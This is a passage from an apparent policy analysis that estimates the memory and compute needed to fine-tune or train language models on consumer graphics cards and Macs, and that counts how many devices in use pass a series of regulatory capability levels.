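| Two 32-bit running averages that Adam keeps of past gradients | 8 |
| **Total** | **16** |

GPT-2's weights take up 3 GB in 16-bit form, but training the model takes 24 GB by this count. Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the device keeps until it has calculated the gradients. As a result, standard software in 2019 could not train GPT-2 on a single 32 GB card.

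Full fine-tuning can take much more memory than the weights, gradients and running averages alone. For one of IBM's Granite models, with roughly two billion parameters, a memory estimator from the software company Red Hat (2026) gives a total of about 56 GB, with a range of 51 to 66 GB. Weights, gradients and running averages account for about 38 GB of that.

Adapter fine-tuning avoids most of this memory use because it leaves the original weights frozen. The software adds two thin grids beside each large grid of weights and trains only those. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds 16.8 million weights, while two added grids with a thickness of 16 hold 131,072 in total, less than 1 per cent as many. Only the added weights need gradients and running averages, so the memory requirement falls from 16 bytes per parameter to about two, plus overhead. A variant called QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights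 to four bits each, which reduces the requirement to half a byte per parameter, plus overhead.

For a model with eight billion parameters, the three methods compare as follows. The documented minimums come from Unsloth, a company that makes widely used fine-tuning software.

| Method | Before overhead | Documented minimum | Lowest level with enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 128 GB | not listed | none on one device at the level's minimum |
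| 16-bit adapters | 16 GB | 22 GB | Level 2 |
| Adapters on 4-bit weights | 4 GB | 6 GB | Level 6 |

Training 16-bit adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model takes more than 16 GB of memory, because the weights alone take 16 GB and training adds overhead. Llama-3.1-8B has 8.03 billion parameters, and its weights take 16.06 GB according to FinLoRA's *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis*. Cards with 24 GB, such as the RTX 4090 at Level 3 and the RTX 3090 at Level 4, have enough memory, but the minimums for their levels do not guarantee enough.

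Red Hat notes that if the software compresses the model to 4 bits on the graphics card, the uncompressed version has to fit there first, so an 8 GB card would fail before fine-tuning began. Publishers can avoid this problem by offering an already compressed copy, as Unsloth does for some models.

### Fine-tuning takes hours, if the model fits

Ten million tokens, or 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, is a large amount of text for an individual's fine-tuning project. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on it takes 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^7, or about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. With adapters the figure is closer to 3 × 10^17, because the software does not calculate gradients for the frozen weights. Even at the higher figure, a device at the minimum speed for Level 5 would finish in about 17 hours.

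The fine-tuning would use 1/20,000 of the treaty's 10^22 threshold. Reaching that threshold with the same model would require training on about 200 billion tokens.

In the table below, the full fine-tuning column uses the 16-byte rule without overhead. The adapter columns show the largest model on Unsloth's list whose minimum memory requirement the device meets. The times are for the eight-billion-parameter example and assume the device can hold it.

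| Level | Memory (GB) | Full fine-tuning | 16-bit adapters | 4-bit weights | Time for 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 5 billion | 32 billion | 90 billion | 20 minutes |
| 2 | 32 | 2 billion | 11 billion | 40 billion | 1.7 hours |
| 3 | 16 | 1 billion | 3 billion | 14 billion | 3.3 hours |
| 4 | 12 | 0.75 billion | 3 billion | 14 billion | 6.7 hours |
| 5 | 8 | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 11 billion | 17 hours |
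| 6 | 8 | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 11 billion | 2.8 days |

Levels 5 and 6 can fine-tune the same models, although one is four times as fast as the other. Some entries leave almost no spare memory. For example, a three-billion-parameter model with 16-bit adapters needs all 8 GB, and Unsloth says its figures are absolute minimums and that some models need more.

A good gaming card can still fine-tune larger current models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters, and Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 Fine-tuning Guide* says 24 GB is enough to fine-tune it with 4-bit weights. The same guide lists more than 36 GB for ordinary adapters, which looks too low for 16-bit weights, since the weights alone would take up 54 GB. Unsloth's general list gives 64 GB for a model of that size.

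Some models need much more memory than their speed requirements would suggest. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about three billion of them for any one token, so processing ten million tokens takes less computation than it does for the eight-billion-parameter model. But all 35 billion parameters still have to be in memory. Unsloth's Japanese-language guide to Qwen3.5 lists a requirement of 74 GB for 16-bit adapters, and only Level 1 guarantees that much memory.

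Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the software rewards the better ones, can also need extra memory because the device has to generate text as well as train. *EpiLoRA* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model and found that a 48 GB card could hold only setups with 8-bit weights. Unsloth says 24 GB is enough for Qwen3.8-27B.

### Borrowing memory from the rest of the computer

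Usable memory, the measure behind Levels 1 to 6, is not an absolute limit on training. Schultheis and Alistarh trained all the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card with 16 GB of memory, although the job needs 112 GB by the 16-byte rule. The card is close to the Level 4 minimum and has about a third of the RTX 4090's speed.

The software keeps most of the data in the computer's main memory and moves it to the graphics card as needed. The card processes a model's layers in order, so it can work on one layer while the next one loads. Storing Adam's averages in 16 bits instead of 32 saves more space. The computer still needs about 54 GB of main memory, near the limit of a high-end gaming PC.

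The delay was small. The RTX 5060 Ti processed 1,400 tokens per second, or about ten million in two hours. Four RTX 4090s in one workstation processed 3,400 tokens per second on a 32-billion-parameter model, which would need 512 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. A count based on graphics card memory alone can therefore understate what a well-equipped owner can fine-tune.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

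Data can matter as much as hardware. When nanochat's developers switched to a different training dataset in March 2026, the time needed to match GPT-2 on the same eight H100s fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, according to a copy of the project's leaderboard on GitLink. Fine-tuning needs far less text, but somebody has to collect or write it. Nvidia lists a dataset of 1,000 or more examples as a requirement for one type of fine-tuning.

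Finishing a training run does not guarantee a better model. Schultheis and Alistarh fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on school mathematics problems and raised its score from 6 to about 36 per cent when tested without worked examples. Qwen2.5-14B, whose developers had already trained it on a great deal of mathematics, scored about 84 per cent with five worked examples both before and after fine-tuning. In *EpiLoRA*, 100 steps of reinforcement learning changed one mathematics score by no more than a percentage point, though that experiment was designed to compare resource use. An experienced developer is more likely to choose useful data and workable settings, while a beginner may use several runs' worth of computing on failed attempts.

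Slow memory can also leave a processor idle. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, can fit a seven-billion-parameter model entirely in its 128 GB of unified memory. But it reads that memory at only about 300 GB per second, less than a third of the RTX 4090's rate. With 16-bit numbers, Schultheis and Alistarh measured processor utilisation of 63 per cent on the seven-billion-parameter model and 44 per cent on one with half a billion parameters.

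Devices working as a group lose some of their combined speed because they have to exchange data. H100s can do this at 900 GB per second, compared with 64 for RTX 4090s, which cannot communicate directly and have to send data through the host computer. Software can recover some of the lost speed. By changing how the cards exchange data, Schultheis and Alistarh raised the training speed of a 14-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens per second, but their software works only within a single computer. Sixteen cards would normally occupy several computers joined by a slower network, and cards in different homes would have slower links still. The estimate of 90 days for 16 Level 2 cards to reach 10^22 FLOP is therefore optimistic unless their owner can keep utilisation at 40 per cent across the network.

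## How many gaming graphics cards pass each level?

About 39 million gaming graphics processors now in use pass Level 4, the level of a mid-range card such as the RTX 5070. About 900,000 pass Level 2, and none passes Level 1. These central figures lie between two estimates that differ by a factor of two to three. One is based on the number of graphics boards that manufacturers ship, and the other on a monthly survey of users of Steam, the largest online shop for PC games.

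### Boards shipped and boards still in use

The market research firm Jon Peddie Research publishes quarterly shipments of graphics boards for desktop PCs. Makers shipped 12.0 million boards in the third quarter of 2025 (Peddie 2025, *Global add-in board market*), 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Peddie, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*), and 11.2 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Peddie 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). The last of these reports also gives a total of 44.8 million for 2025.

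The second-quarter figure was 10 per cent higher than the first-quarter figure, so the first must have been about 11.4 million. That brings the total from January 2025 to September 2026 to about 80 million boards. Sales were slower before 2025. The figure for the third quarter of 2025 was 47.5 per cent higher than a year earlier, which implies 8.1 million boards in the third quarter of 2024, or about 33 million a year.

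Even the shipment figures are uncertain. Peddie (2026), in *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*, put the fall in desktop board shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 4 per cent. A week later, the board report from Peddie's firm put it at 9.9 per cent, a difference of about 700,000 boards.

Estimating the installed base from shipments requires knowing how long cards stay in use, and the firm's forecasts imply a little under five years. Peddie expects 193 million boards in use at the end of 2030, with yearly shipments falling by 2.5 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, 193 million boards is about 4.7 years of shipments. The firm's December 2025 forecast was much lower, at 152 million boards in 2029, but it started from the slower sales of 2024 and implies a similar service life of about 4.8 years. Five years is therefore a reasonable central value, with three and seven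 as the low and high values. Resale can keep a card in use for longer, but it doesn't add a card to the count.

The firm's free summaries don't break shipments down by model, but their totals give an average price. The 12.0 million boards shipped in the third quarter of 2025 were worth $8.8 billion, or about $730 each. *The RTX 5070 is now the most popular GPU on Steam* (Murtaza, 2026) lists that card at $550, well below the average. A few very expensive cards can pull up an average, but it would be hard to reach $730 if most boards were entry-level.

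Steam is the best public guide to the mix of models. About 60 per cent of the current-generation desktop cards on Steam pass Level 4. The share among all boards shipped must be lower, because makers also sell older and cheaper boards, many of them for office PCs. Reducing the 60 per cent by a quarter gives 45 per cent. The size of that reduction is a judgement, as are the shares for earlier years in the table.

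| Period of sale | Boards shipped (million) | Share passing Level 4 | Boards passing (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to September 2026 | 80 | 45% | 36 |
| October 2023 to December 2024 | 41 | 35% | 14 |
| October 2021 to September 2023 | 66 | 15% | 10 |
| October 2019 to September 2021 | 90 | 2% | 2 |

The last row assumes that makers shipped boards at the 2025 rate. If boards stay in use for three years, only the first two rows count, and 50 million boards pass Level 4. The total is 60 million if they stay in use for five years and 62 million for seven.

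Service life makes little difference at Level 4 because few cards sold before 2023 were fast enough and had 12 GB of memory. It makes a large difference at Level 5, which some cards from 2018 pass. If 80, 70, 60 and 30 per cent of the boards in the four periods pass Level 5, the total is 93 million for a three-year life, 132 million for five years and 159 million for seven. At Level 3, shares of 15, 9, 3 and 0 per cent give 18 million boards for a five-year life. Only the RTX 5090 passes Level 2. If it made up 2 per cent of boards shipped since January 2025, makers have shipped about 1.6 million of them.

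### Named cards on Steam

Every month Valve, which runs Steam, asks a sample of users for permission to record their hardware. The results are percentages rather than numbers of machines and cover only people who opt in, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey*. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* lists the RTX 5070 as the most common card in November 2026, at 3.68 per cent of surveyed systems, just ahead of the RTX 3060 at 3.57 per cent.

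Counting cards at each level requires the share of every model, and the fullest table is Valve's (2026) for September. That month was unusual, because the share of users with Steam set to Simplified Chinese rose by 7.42 points to 31.39 per cent, and the RTX 5070 rose by 2.30 points to 5.86 per cent. *September Steam Survey* (Schroth, 2026) links the two increases. In October the RTX 3060 returned to first place, which *GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal* (Lilly, 2026) attributes to shifting regional participation.

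The same thing had happened on a larger scale in February, when the RTX 5070's share rose from 2.87 to 9.42 per cent in one month. If Steam runs on 130 million PCs, that would mean 8.5 million more of this one model, but makers ship fewer than four million desktop boards of all models a month. The survey had sampled a different group of people, and the number of cards had barely changed.

The September table also lists each card's change since August, so subtracting that change gives August's shares. In August the RTX 5070 had 3.56 per cent and the RTX 3060 had 3.76 per cent, both close to their November values, so August is a better basis for the count than September. The next table sorts the cards named in the August data by level, using makers' specifications.

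| Level | Desktop cards that pass this level but no higher one | Laptop chips | Share of Steam PCs | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | RTX 5090 | none | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | RTX 5080, 4090, 4080 Super; RX 9070 XT, 9070, 7900 XTX, 7900 XT; half of RX 9060 XT | none listed | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| 4 | RTX 5070 Ti, 5070, 4080, 4070 Ti Super, 4070 Ti, 4070 Super, 4070, 3090, 3080 Ti; RX 7800 XT, 7700 XT | RTX 5070 Ti, 4080 | 12.9% | 18.9% |
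| 5 | RTX 5060 Ti, 5060, 5050, 4060 Ti, 4060, 3080, 3070 Ti, 3070, 3060 Ti, 3060; most of the RTX 20 series; RX 7600; most of the RX 6000 series; half of RX 9060 XT | RTX 5070, 5060, 5050, 4070, 4060, 3070 Ti, 3070 | 35.0% | 53.9% |

With September's shares, 21.8 per cent of PCs would be at Level 4 or above instead of 18.9 per cent, because so many of the extra cards were RTX 5070s. The Level 3 figures are almost the same in both months.

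AMD's cards, whose names start with RX, rank higher than their prices suggest. AMD gives the RX 9070 XT a 16-bit matrix speed of 195 TFLOP/s, not far below the RTX 5090's 209.5, and lists no lower speed for 32-bit running totals. AMD's cards account for 2.7 of the 6.0 points at Level 3. If regulators halved AMD's figures, as Nvidia's half-speed limit does for its gaming cards, the RX 9070 XT would drop to 97.5 TFLOP/s and just miss Level 3.

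Some names in Valve's list cover more than one version of a card. AMD's RX 9060 XT, for example, comes with either 8 or 16 GB, so the count places half of these cards at Level 3 and half at Level 5. The RX 6000 series has no matrix units, so its place at Level 5 is based on the 16-bit speed of its shaders. Leaving the series out would lower the Level 5 share by less than two percentage points.

The number of PCs is less certain than the shares. Valve reported 132 million monthly active users for 2021. Steam has grown since then, and the number of users differs from the number of PCs because some people share a PC and others own two. A central value of 130 million PCs, multiplied by Steam's shares, gives 0.5 million graphics processors at Level 2, 7.8 million at Level 3, 25 million at Level 4 and 70 million at Level 5. A low value of 100 million PCs reduces each figure by about a quarter.

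### Laptop chips with desktop names

As with the RTX 5090, the laptop version of a card is often slower than the desktop version and has less memory. The laptop page of NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX* lists headline speeds in AI TOPS, which are 16 times the rated speed for this generation. It also lists clock ranges, because laptop makers choose how much power the chip may draw. Multiplying the clock speed by the number of cores and by four operations per core per cycle gives a lower estimate of rated speed.

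| Chip | Laptop memory (GB) | Rated speed from the headline figure (TFLOP/s) | From the clock range (TFLOP/s) | Laptop level | Desktop level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 24 | 114 | 67–91 | 3 or 4 | 2 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 | 83 | 46–70 | 4 or 5 | 3 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 12 | 62 | 34–52 | 4 or 5 | 4 |
| RTX 5070 | 8 or 12 | 49.9 | 26–43 | 5 | 4 |
| RTX 5060 | 8 | 36 | 19–33 | 5 or 6 | 5 |

The RTX 5070 laptop chip falls 0.1 TFLOP/s short of Level 4, even on the generous measure. A list of regulated products that identified them only by name would either wrongly include these laptops or wrongly leave out the desktop RTX 5070.

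Many older laptops have too little memory to pass. The desktop RTX 3060 usually has 12 GB and passes Level 5, while the laptop version has 6 GB and fails even Level 6. The RTX 4050 laptop chip also has 6 GB. Those two laptop chips were in about 3.4 per cent of Steam PCs in August.

If each chip's headline speed determines its level, named laptop chips account for only 0.6 percentage points at Level 4, or about 750,000 machines, and 9.3 points at Level 5, or 12 million. Valve's September table doesn't list the RTX 5090 or RTX 4090 laptop chips, so the number of laptops at Level 3 is unknown, though probably small.

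### Why the memory table gives the wrong answer

Valve also publishes a table of graphics memory, which may be a quicker way to find cards with 16 GB or more. In July 2026, 16 GB was the most common size, at 25.90 per cent of systems, ahead of 8 GB at 25.32 per cent. PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec* took this as a sign that gamers were buying high-end cards, but HotHardware suspected a quirk in the survey because the most common cards listed by name had 8 or 12 GB.

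The shares of the named cards support HotHardware's claim. In September, the memory table gave 16 GB a share of 27.21 per cent, but the named cards that always have 16 GB, such as the RTX 5080 and the RX 9070 XT, added up to 8.1 per cent. Three more models, the RTX 5060 Ti, RTX 4060 Ti and RX 9060 XT, come with either 8 or 16 GB. Even if all of these had 16 GB, the total would be 15.4 per cent.

| Memory in September 2026 | Memory table | Sum of named cards | Gap (points) |
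|---|---|---|---|
| 12 GB | 13.1% | 15.9% | −2.9 |
| 16 GB | 27.2% | 8.1% to 15.4% | 11.8 to 19.2 |
| 24 GB | 5.5% | 1.4% | 4.1 |
| 32 GB | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.0 |

At 16 GB, the table's total exceeds that of the named cards by at least 11.8 points, or about 15 million PCs. Cards that Valve groups as "Other" cannot account for the gap, since they made up only 8.82 per cent of systems and many of them are old. At 12 GB, the named cards instead exceed the table's total. This may be because Steam recorded some 12 GB cards as having more memory than they do. The table also listed 0.50 per cent of systems as having 64 GB, which is more than any gaming card has.

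Valve admitted in February 2026 that Steam was misreporting the memory of some cards (NewMaxx, *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings*, 2026). But in November the 16 GB share fell by 9.28 points in a month while the table of named cards barely moved. TechPowerUp suggests that a reporting bug was responsible, though Valve has not confirmed this. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) gives the new share as 17.07 per cent, while TechPowerUp gives 17.7. Both figures are still higher than the named 16 GB models can account for, if those models' shares were close to August's.

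Even without errors, the memory table would not be enough to count the cards that meet both the speed and memory requirements. For example, an RTX 4060 Ti with 16 GB has enough memory for Level 3 but less than half the required speed.

### Cards that Steam misses

For desktop cards alone, the count from shipments is two to three times the count from Steam.

| Level | Steam, 130 million PCs (million) | Shipments, five-year life (million) | Ratio |
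|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 18 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 24 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 58 | 132 | 2.3 |

An error in the number of Steam PCs could explain only part of this gap, because Steam would need to run on about 330 million PCs to match the shipments at Level 4. A wrong guess about the mix of models can't explain all of it either. In August, about 20 million Steam PCs had a desktop card from the current generation, the RTX 50 or RX 9000 series. By then, makers had shipped about 76 million boards since the start of 2025, and most of those were unlikely to be older designs.

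The table misses some graphics cards that are in Steam PCs. Many recent processors have a built-in graphics chip, and Steam may record that chip instead of the graphics card when both are active. Club386's *AMD Radeon RX 9070 XT finally appears in Steam Hardware Survey* gives this as the reason the RX 9070 XT was absent until May 2026, more than a year after its release. In September, three generic entries for AMD's built-in graphics covered 2.64 per cent of systems, or about 3.4 million PCs. An unknown number of these PCs also have a graphics card.

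Other cards are in machines where nobody plays games through Steam. A laboratory may fit four RTX 4090s in a workstation, as Schultheis and Alistarh did for their training experiments, and a company may put RTX 5090s in servers and rent them out by the hour. Offices use graphics cards for design and video editing. Former cryptocurrency mines may still hold cards from 2020 to 2022, most of which would be at Level 5 or below. PCs in internet cafés do run Steam, but many people use each one, so a survey of users can count the same PC several times or not at all.

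The suppliers' market shares hint at where the missing cards are. AMD had about 9 per cent of board shipments in the third quarter of 2026 and 5 per cent at the end of 2025, according to TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back*. On Steam in August, AMD had 15 per cent of the current-generation desktop cards. So Nvidia's cards are more likely than AMD's to be outside Steam users' PCs. Heavy use in AI work, where Nvidia's software dominates, could explain this, but so could office PCs with cheap Nvidia boards, which don't pass the higher levels.

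Shipments also overstate the number of cards in use, since a card counts as shipped while it is still in a warehouse. Three months' stock would be about 11 million cards, five million of them at Level 4. Cards that owners have replaced but kept are harder to classify, because they are idle but a rule on possession would still cover them.

### The count at Levels 2 to 5

The low estimate in the next table uses Steam's shares with 100 million PCs. The high estimate uses shipments with a seven-year service life. The central desktop estimate is the geometric mean of the Steam count for 130 million PCs and the shipments count for a five-year life. The geometric mean is the natural midpoint when two estimates differ by a ratio. Peddie's free summaries don't include unit figures for laptop graphics cards, so the central and high estimates raise the Steam laptop count by the same proportion as the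 desktop count.

| Level | Low (million) | Central (million) | High (million) | Laptops in the central figure (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 | not counted |
| 4 | 19 | 39 | 64 | 1 |
| 5 | 54 | 106 | 190 | 18 |

A rule at Level 4 would cover about 27 million more graphics processors than one at Level 3. The largest proportional increase is from Level 2 to Level 3, where the central count grows thirteenfold. Lowering the threshold to Level 6 would add comparatively few gaming cards, about five percentage points of Steam PCs. More than half of those PCs have an RTX 3050.

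The range leaves out some sources of error. The high estimate would rise if more than 45 per cent of recent boards passed Level 4, which is possible given the average price of $730. The high estimate may also include some professional workstation cards, which need a separate count.

### The memory shortage of 2026

In 2026, demand from AI data centres raised the price of memory for everything else. Cards with more than 8 GB became especially expensive, according to Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs*. Every card at Level 4 or above has more than 8 GB.

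At first, higher prices brought more sales. TechSpot's *GPU shipments surged 12% despite weaker PC demand and higher memory costs* (2026) reported that shipments of separate graphics processors for desktops and laptops rose by 12.2 per cent in the second quarter and were 14.1 per cent above the previous year. High-end desktop boards sold particularly well. Peddie suggests that people were rushing to buy before prices rose further. Peddie's *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y* reported that total laptop graphics shipments, including built-in chips, grew by 16.8 per cent.

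The rush ended in the third quarter. Board shipments usually grow by 13.6 per cent between the second and third quarters, but this time they fell by 9.9 per cent. Peddie (2026), in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, attributes the fall to component costs and early buying. Laptop graphics fell by 9.6 per cent. None of these figures separates 16 GB cards from 8 GB ones, and Steam's memory table is too unreliable to do so. The RTX 5090's share of Steam PCs was steady at 0.43 per cent in one of the 2026 surveys, according to HotHardware's *Radeon RX 9070 XT Dethrones Older GPUs As Steam's Top AMD Card*, and was 0.41 per cent in August by Valve's figures, so the number of gamers with a Level 2 card was probably not growing quickly.

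According to tbreak, Nvidia has also brought back the 12 GB RTX 3060, a 2021 design that passes only Level 5. Peddie expects some makers to keep memory sizes the same for longer, which would slow ordinary cards' move into Levels 3 and 4.

The firm now forecasts that board shipments will fall to 33.6 million in 2028, a quarter fewer than in 2025. If 45 per cent of them still pass Level 4, makers would ship about 15 million Level 4 cards that year, compared with 20 million at the 2025 rate. If cards stay in use for five years, only about five million Level 4 cards a year would go out of use before late 2028, because few of them are old. The number of Level 4 cards in use would therefore keep growing by roughly ten million a year, even with the shortage.

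## How many unified-memory computers and workstations pass each level?

Unified-memory computers and workstations add about 10 million devices to the 39 million gaming processors already counted at Level 4. About five million of these machines have at least 64 GB of memory that the graphics processor can use, twice as much as any gaming card has. Only about one in 25 of those five million reaches 200 TFLOP/s, the Level 2 speed.

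Computing power and memory need separate counts because devices with similar speed can differ greatly in memory. The 2025 Mac Studio with Apple's M3 Ultra chip and 512 GB of memory reaches only about 29 TFLOP/s, which puts it at Level 5 alongside the RTX 3070, a gaming card with 8 GB.

### Training on Apple chips and Nvidia cards

Apple publishes no 16-bit matrix speed for its chips, so we have to rely partly on measurements to assign them to a level. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling Apple Silicon Performance for ML Training*, trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on three Macs and on Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card. The Macs ran MLX, Apple's machine-learning software.

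| Machine | Memory (GB) | 32-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Examples per pass | Seconds per pass | Examples per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 Ultra | 192 | 27 | 8 | 2.71 | 2.95 |
| RTX A6000 | 48 | 39 | 8 | 2.77 | 2.89 |
| M2 Max | 64 | 14 | 4 | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| M2 Pro | 32 | 7 | 2 | 8.69 | 0.23 |

The near-tie at the top understates Nvidia's advantage because Feng and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, and the A6000's matrix units are much faster with 16-bit ones. *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* (Benazir and Lin, 2025) lists the A6000's 16-bit matrix speed as 309.7 TFLOP/s, which includes the doubling for sparsity. Without that doubling, the speed is 155 TFLOP/s, nearly six times the M2 Ultra's 27. The M2 chips have no matrix units in their graphics processors, and in Feng and colleagues' matrix multiplication tests, MLX was only 20 to 30 per cent faster with 16-bit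 numbers than with 32-bit ones.

The Macs did better when a job was too big for the Nvidia card. Fully training the largest GPT-2 takes more than the RTX 4090's 24 GB, so part of the data had to stay in the computer's main memory. The card then ran more slowly than the M2 Ultra, although its rated speed is about six times as high. Part of the slowdown came from the software. Schultheis and Alistarh later moved data between main memory and a 16 GB gaming card with little delay, so Macs may not always be faster on large jobs.

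Macs also take longer to start each new piece of work on the graphics processor, about 0.15 milliseconds on the M2 Ultra compared with 0.006 on the A6000. But the M2 Ultra used about half as much energy as the A6000 for each step of training a speech-recognition model, and about the same amount as the RTX 4090.

### Running large models

Memory matters more for running a model than for training one. *Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) compares the 32 GB RTX 5090 with two unified-memory machines, an M3 Ultra with 96 GB and an M4 Pro with 64 GB. The table shows how many tokens each machine generated per second.

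| Model | RTX 5090, all in its own memory | RTX 5090, partly in main memory | M3 Ultra | M4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, 30 billion parameters | 151 (6-bit) | not needed | 55 | 54 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 46.5 (3-bit) | 2.3 (4-bit) | 13.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-Next, 80 billion | 76 (2-bit) | 4.7 (4-bit) | 49 | 52 |

The Macs used 4-bit weights throughout. The RTX 5090 was almost three times as fast as the M3 Ultra when the model fitted in the card's memory. The 70-billion-parameter model did not fit at 4 bits, so a quarter of the work moved to the main processor, and the card ran at less than a fifth of the M3 Ultra's speed. Its owner could avoid this by compressing the model further, which would reduce the model's quality somewhat.

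Memory bandwidth explains most of the Llama result. The model's weights occupy at least 35 GB at 4 bits, and the M3 Ultra reads 819 GB per second, so it can generate at most about 23 tokens per second. The M4 Pro has a third of that bandwidth and was about 2.6 times slower. Qwen3-Next uses only about three billion of its parameters for each token, so bandwidth mattered much less, and the cheaper M4 Pro was slightly faster than the M3 Ultra.

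At 40 per cent utilisation, an M3 Ultra would need about 28 years to perform 10^22 FLOP. A rule based only on memory would therefore be a poor way to find machines that can train large models from scratch, though it would make sense for controlling who can run or fine-tune them.

### Which Macs pass?

Most Macs fail every level because their graphics processors are too slow. Apple sells each generation of chips in up to four sizes: a base version, then Pro, Max and Ultra. The M2 Ultra's 76 graphics cores reach 27.2 TFLOP/s, or about 0.36 per core. At that rate, a base M2 with ten cores would reach 3.6 TFLOP/s, less than the 5 that Level 6 requires. Most Pro and Max chips before the M5 generation pass Level 6 but not Level 5, and most Ultras pass Level 5.

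The M5 generation is much faster because Apple added matrix units, which it calls Neural Accelerators, to each graphics core. Apple (2026) puts the peak AI speed of the M5 Ultra, announced in August, at up to 4.3 times that of the M3 Ultra. That would raise the M3 Ultra's 29 TFLOP/s to about 123 TFLOP/s, enough for Level 3. Apple's only training benchmark, in the film-effects program Nuke, shows a smaller gain of up to 3.3 times, which would put the M5 Ultra at about 94 TFLOP/s, in Level 4.

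The M5 Max has half as many cores, so it should reach about 62 TFLOP/s and pass Level 4. HMC Tech's *Apple 32-Core M5 Max*, a third-party specification table, lists the 40-core version at 66 TFLOP/s in one 16-bit format and 33 in another. The higher figure fits Apple's ratio better, so the central estimate uses 66 and the low estimate uses 33.

| Chips | Estimated speed (TFLOP/s) | Highest level |
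|---|---|---|
| M5 Ultra | 123 | 3 |
| M5 Max | 53–66 | 4 |
| M5 Pro; most older Ultras | 21–33 | 5 |
| Base M5; most older Pro and Max chips | 5–18 | 6 |
| Base M1 to M4 | 2.6–4.3 | none |

### How many Macs are in use?

Apple no longer publishes unit sales, so these shipment figures come from analysts. IDC estimates that Apple shipped 23.0 million Macs in 2024 and 25.6 million in 2025, according to IT-Online. MacRumors' *Apple Mac Shipments Grew 9% in Q1 2026, Outpacing Overall PC Market* (2026) reports IDC's estimate of 6.2 million for the first quarter of 2026. 9to5Mac reports that Apple had 9.9 per cent of the 68.2 million PCs shipped in the second quarter, or about 6.8 million. Shipments fell to 5.9 million in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *IDC报告2026Q3全球PC出货量* (2026). The total from January 2024 through the third quarter of 2026 is 67.5 million.

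Other analysts' figures differ from IDC's by up to a fifth in a given quarter. For the third quarter of 2025, IDC counts 6.7 million Macs, while MacTech (2025) reports that IDC's competitor Gartner counts 6.2 million. For the second quarter of 2026, IDC reports growth of 10 per cent, while Counterpoint Research's *Apple Global Market Share by Product Segments (by Volume)* reports 30 per cent and attributes the growth to the MacBook Neo, a new low-priced laptop.

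Estimates of how many Macs are in use differ far more. MacDailyNews' *Mac user base could double over the next decade* (2026) quotes a figure of 260 million Macs. Digital Trends reported testimony by an Apple executive that implies about 100 million active users some years ago. Apple began using its own chips in Macs in late 2020. It shipped about 23 million Macs a year before 2024, and at that rate it has shipped roughly 140 million with its own chips. If 260 million Macs were in use, at least 120 million would still have Intel processors, and those don't affect the counts for Levels 1 to 5.

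The number of Macs with Apple's own chips is therefore easier to bound. The high value of 140 million assumes that all of them are still in use. The low value of 86 million is 100 million users less 14 per cent, the share of Macs on Steam that had Intel processors in December 2025. The central value of 120 million assumes that about one in seven of the 140 million has gone out of use.

Steam also provides a rough split by chip. MacTrast's *M4 is The Top Apple Silicon Chip Among Mac Gamers on Steam* reports that base M1 to M4 chips made up about 58 per cent of Macs in that survey, Pro chips 19 per cent and Max chips 7 per cent. Excluding Intel machines, Pro and Max chips account for about 31 per cent. Gamers may not be typical Mac users, but TelemetryDeck's *Mac Models Market Share in 2025* (2025) suggests that this share isn't an overestimate. Two MacBook Pro models from 2021, both sold only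 with Pro or Max chips, alone made up 30 per cent of Macs in its data.

If 31 per cent of 120 million Macs reach Level 6, that is 37 million machines. Base M5 models add about seven million, assuming they made up 40 per cent of Mac sales from April to September 2026 and two million were sold earlier. The largest uncertainty is the base M4, the most common Mac chip on Steam. Its ten cores reach a little over 4 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, which is below Level 6. Feng and colleagues measured a 20 to 30 per cent gain with 16-bit numbers, which would raise the M4 to about 5 TFLOP/s. If regulators accepted that measurement, about 28 million more Macs would pass.

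The counts at the higher levels depend on how many people bought the larger M5 chips. Apple shipped about 12.7 million Macs from April to September 2026, after putting M5 chips in the MacBook Air and the larger MacBook Pros. If 18 per cent had an M5 Pro and 6 per cent an M5 Max, that would be about 2.3 million Macs with an M5 Pro and 0.8 million with an M5 Max. These percentages are slightly below the Steam shares to allow for the Neo.

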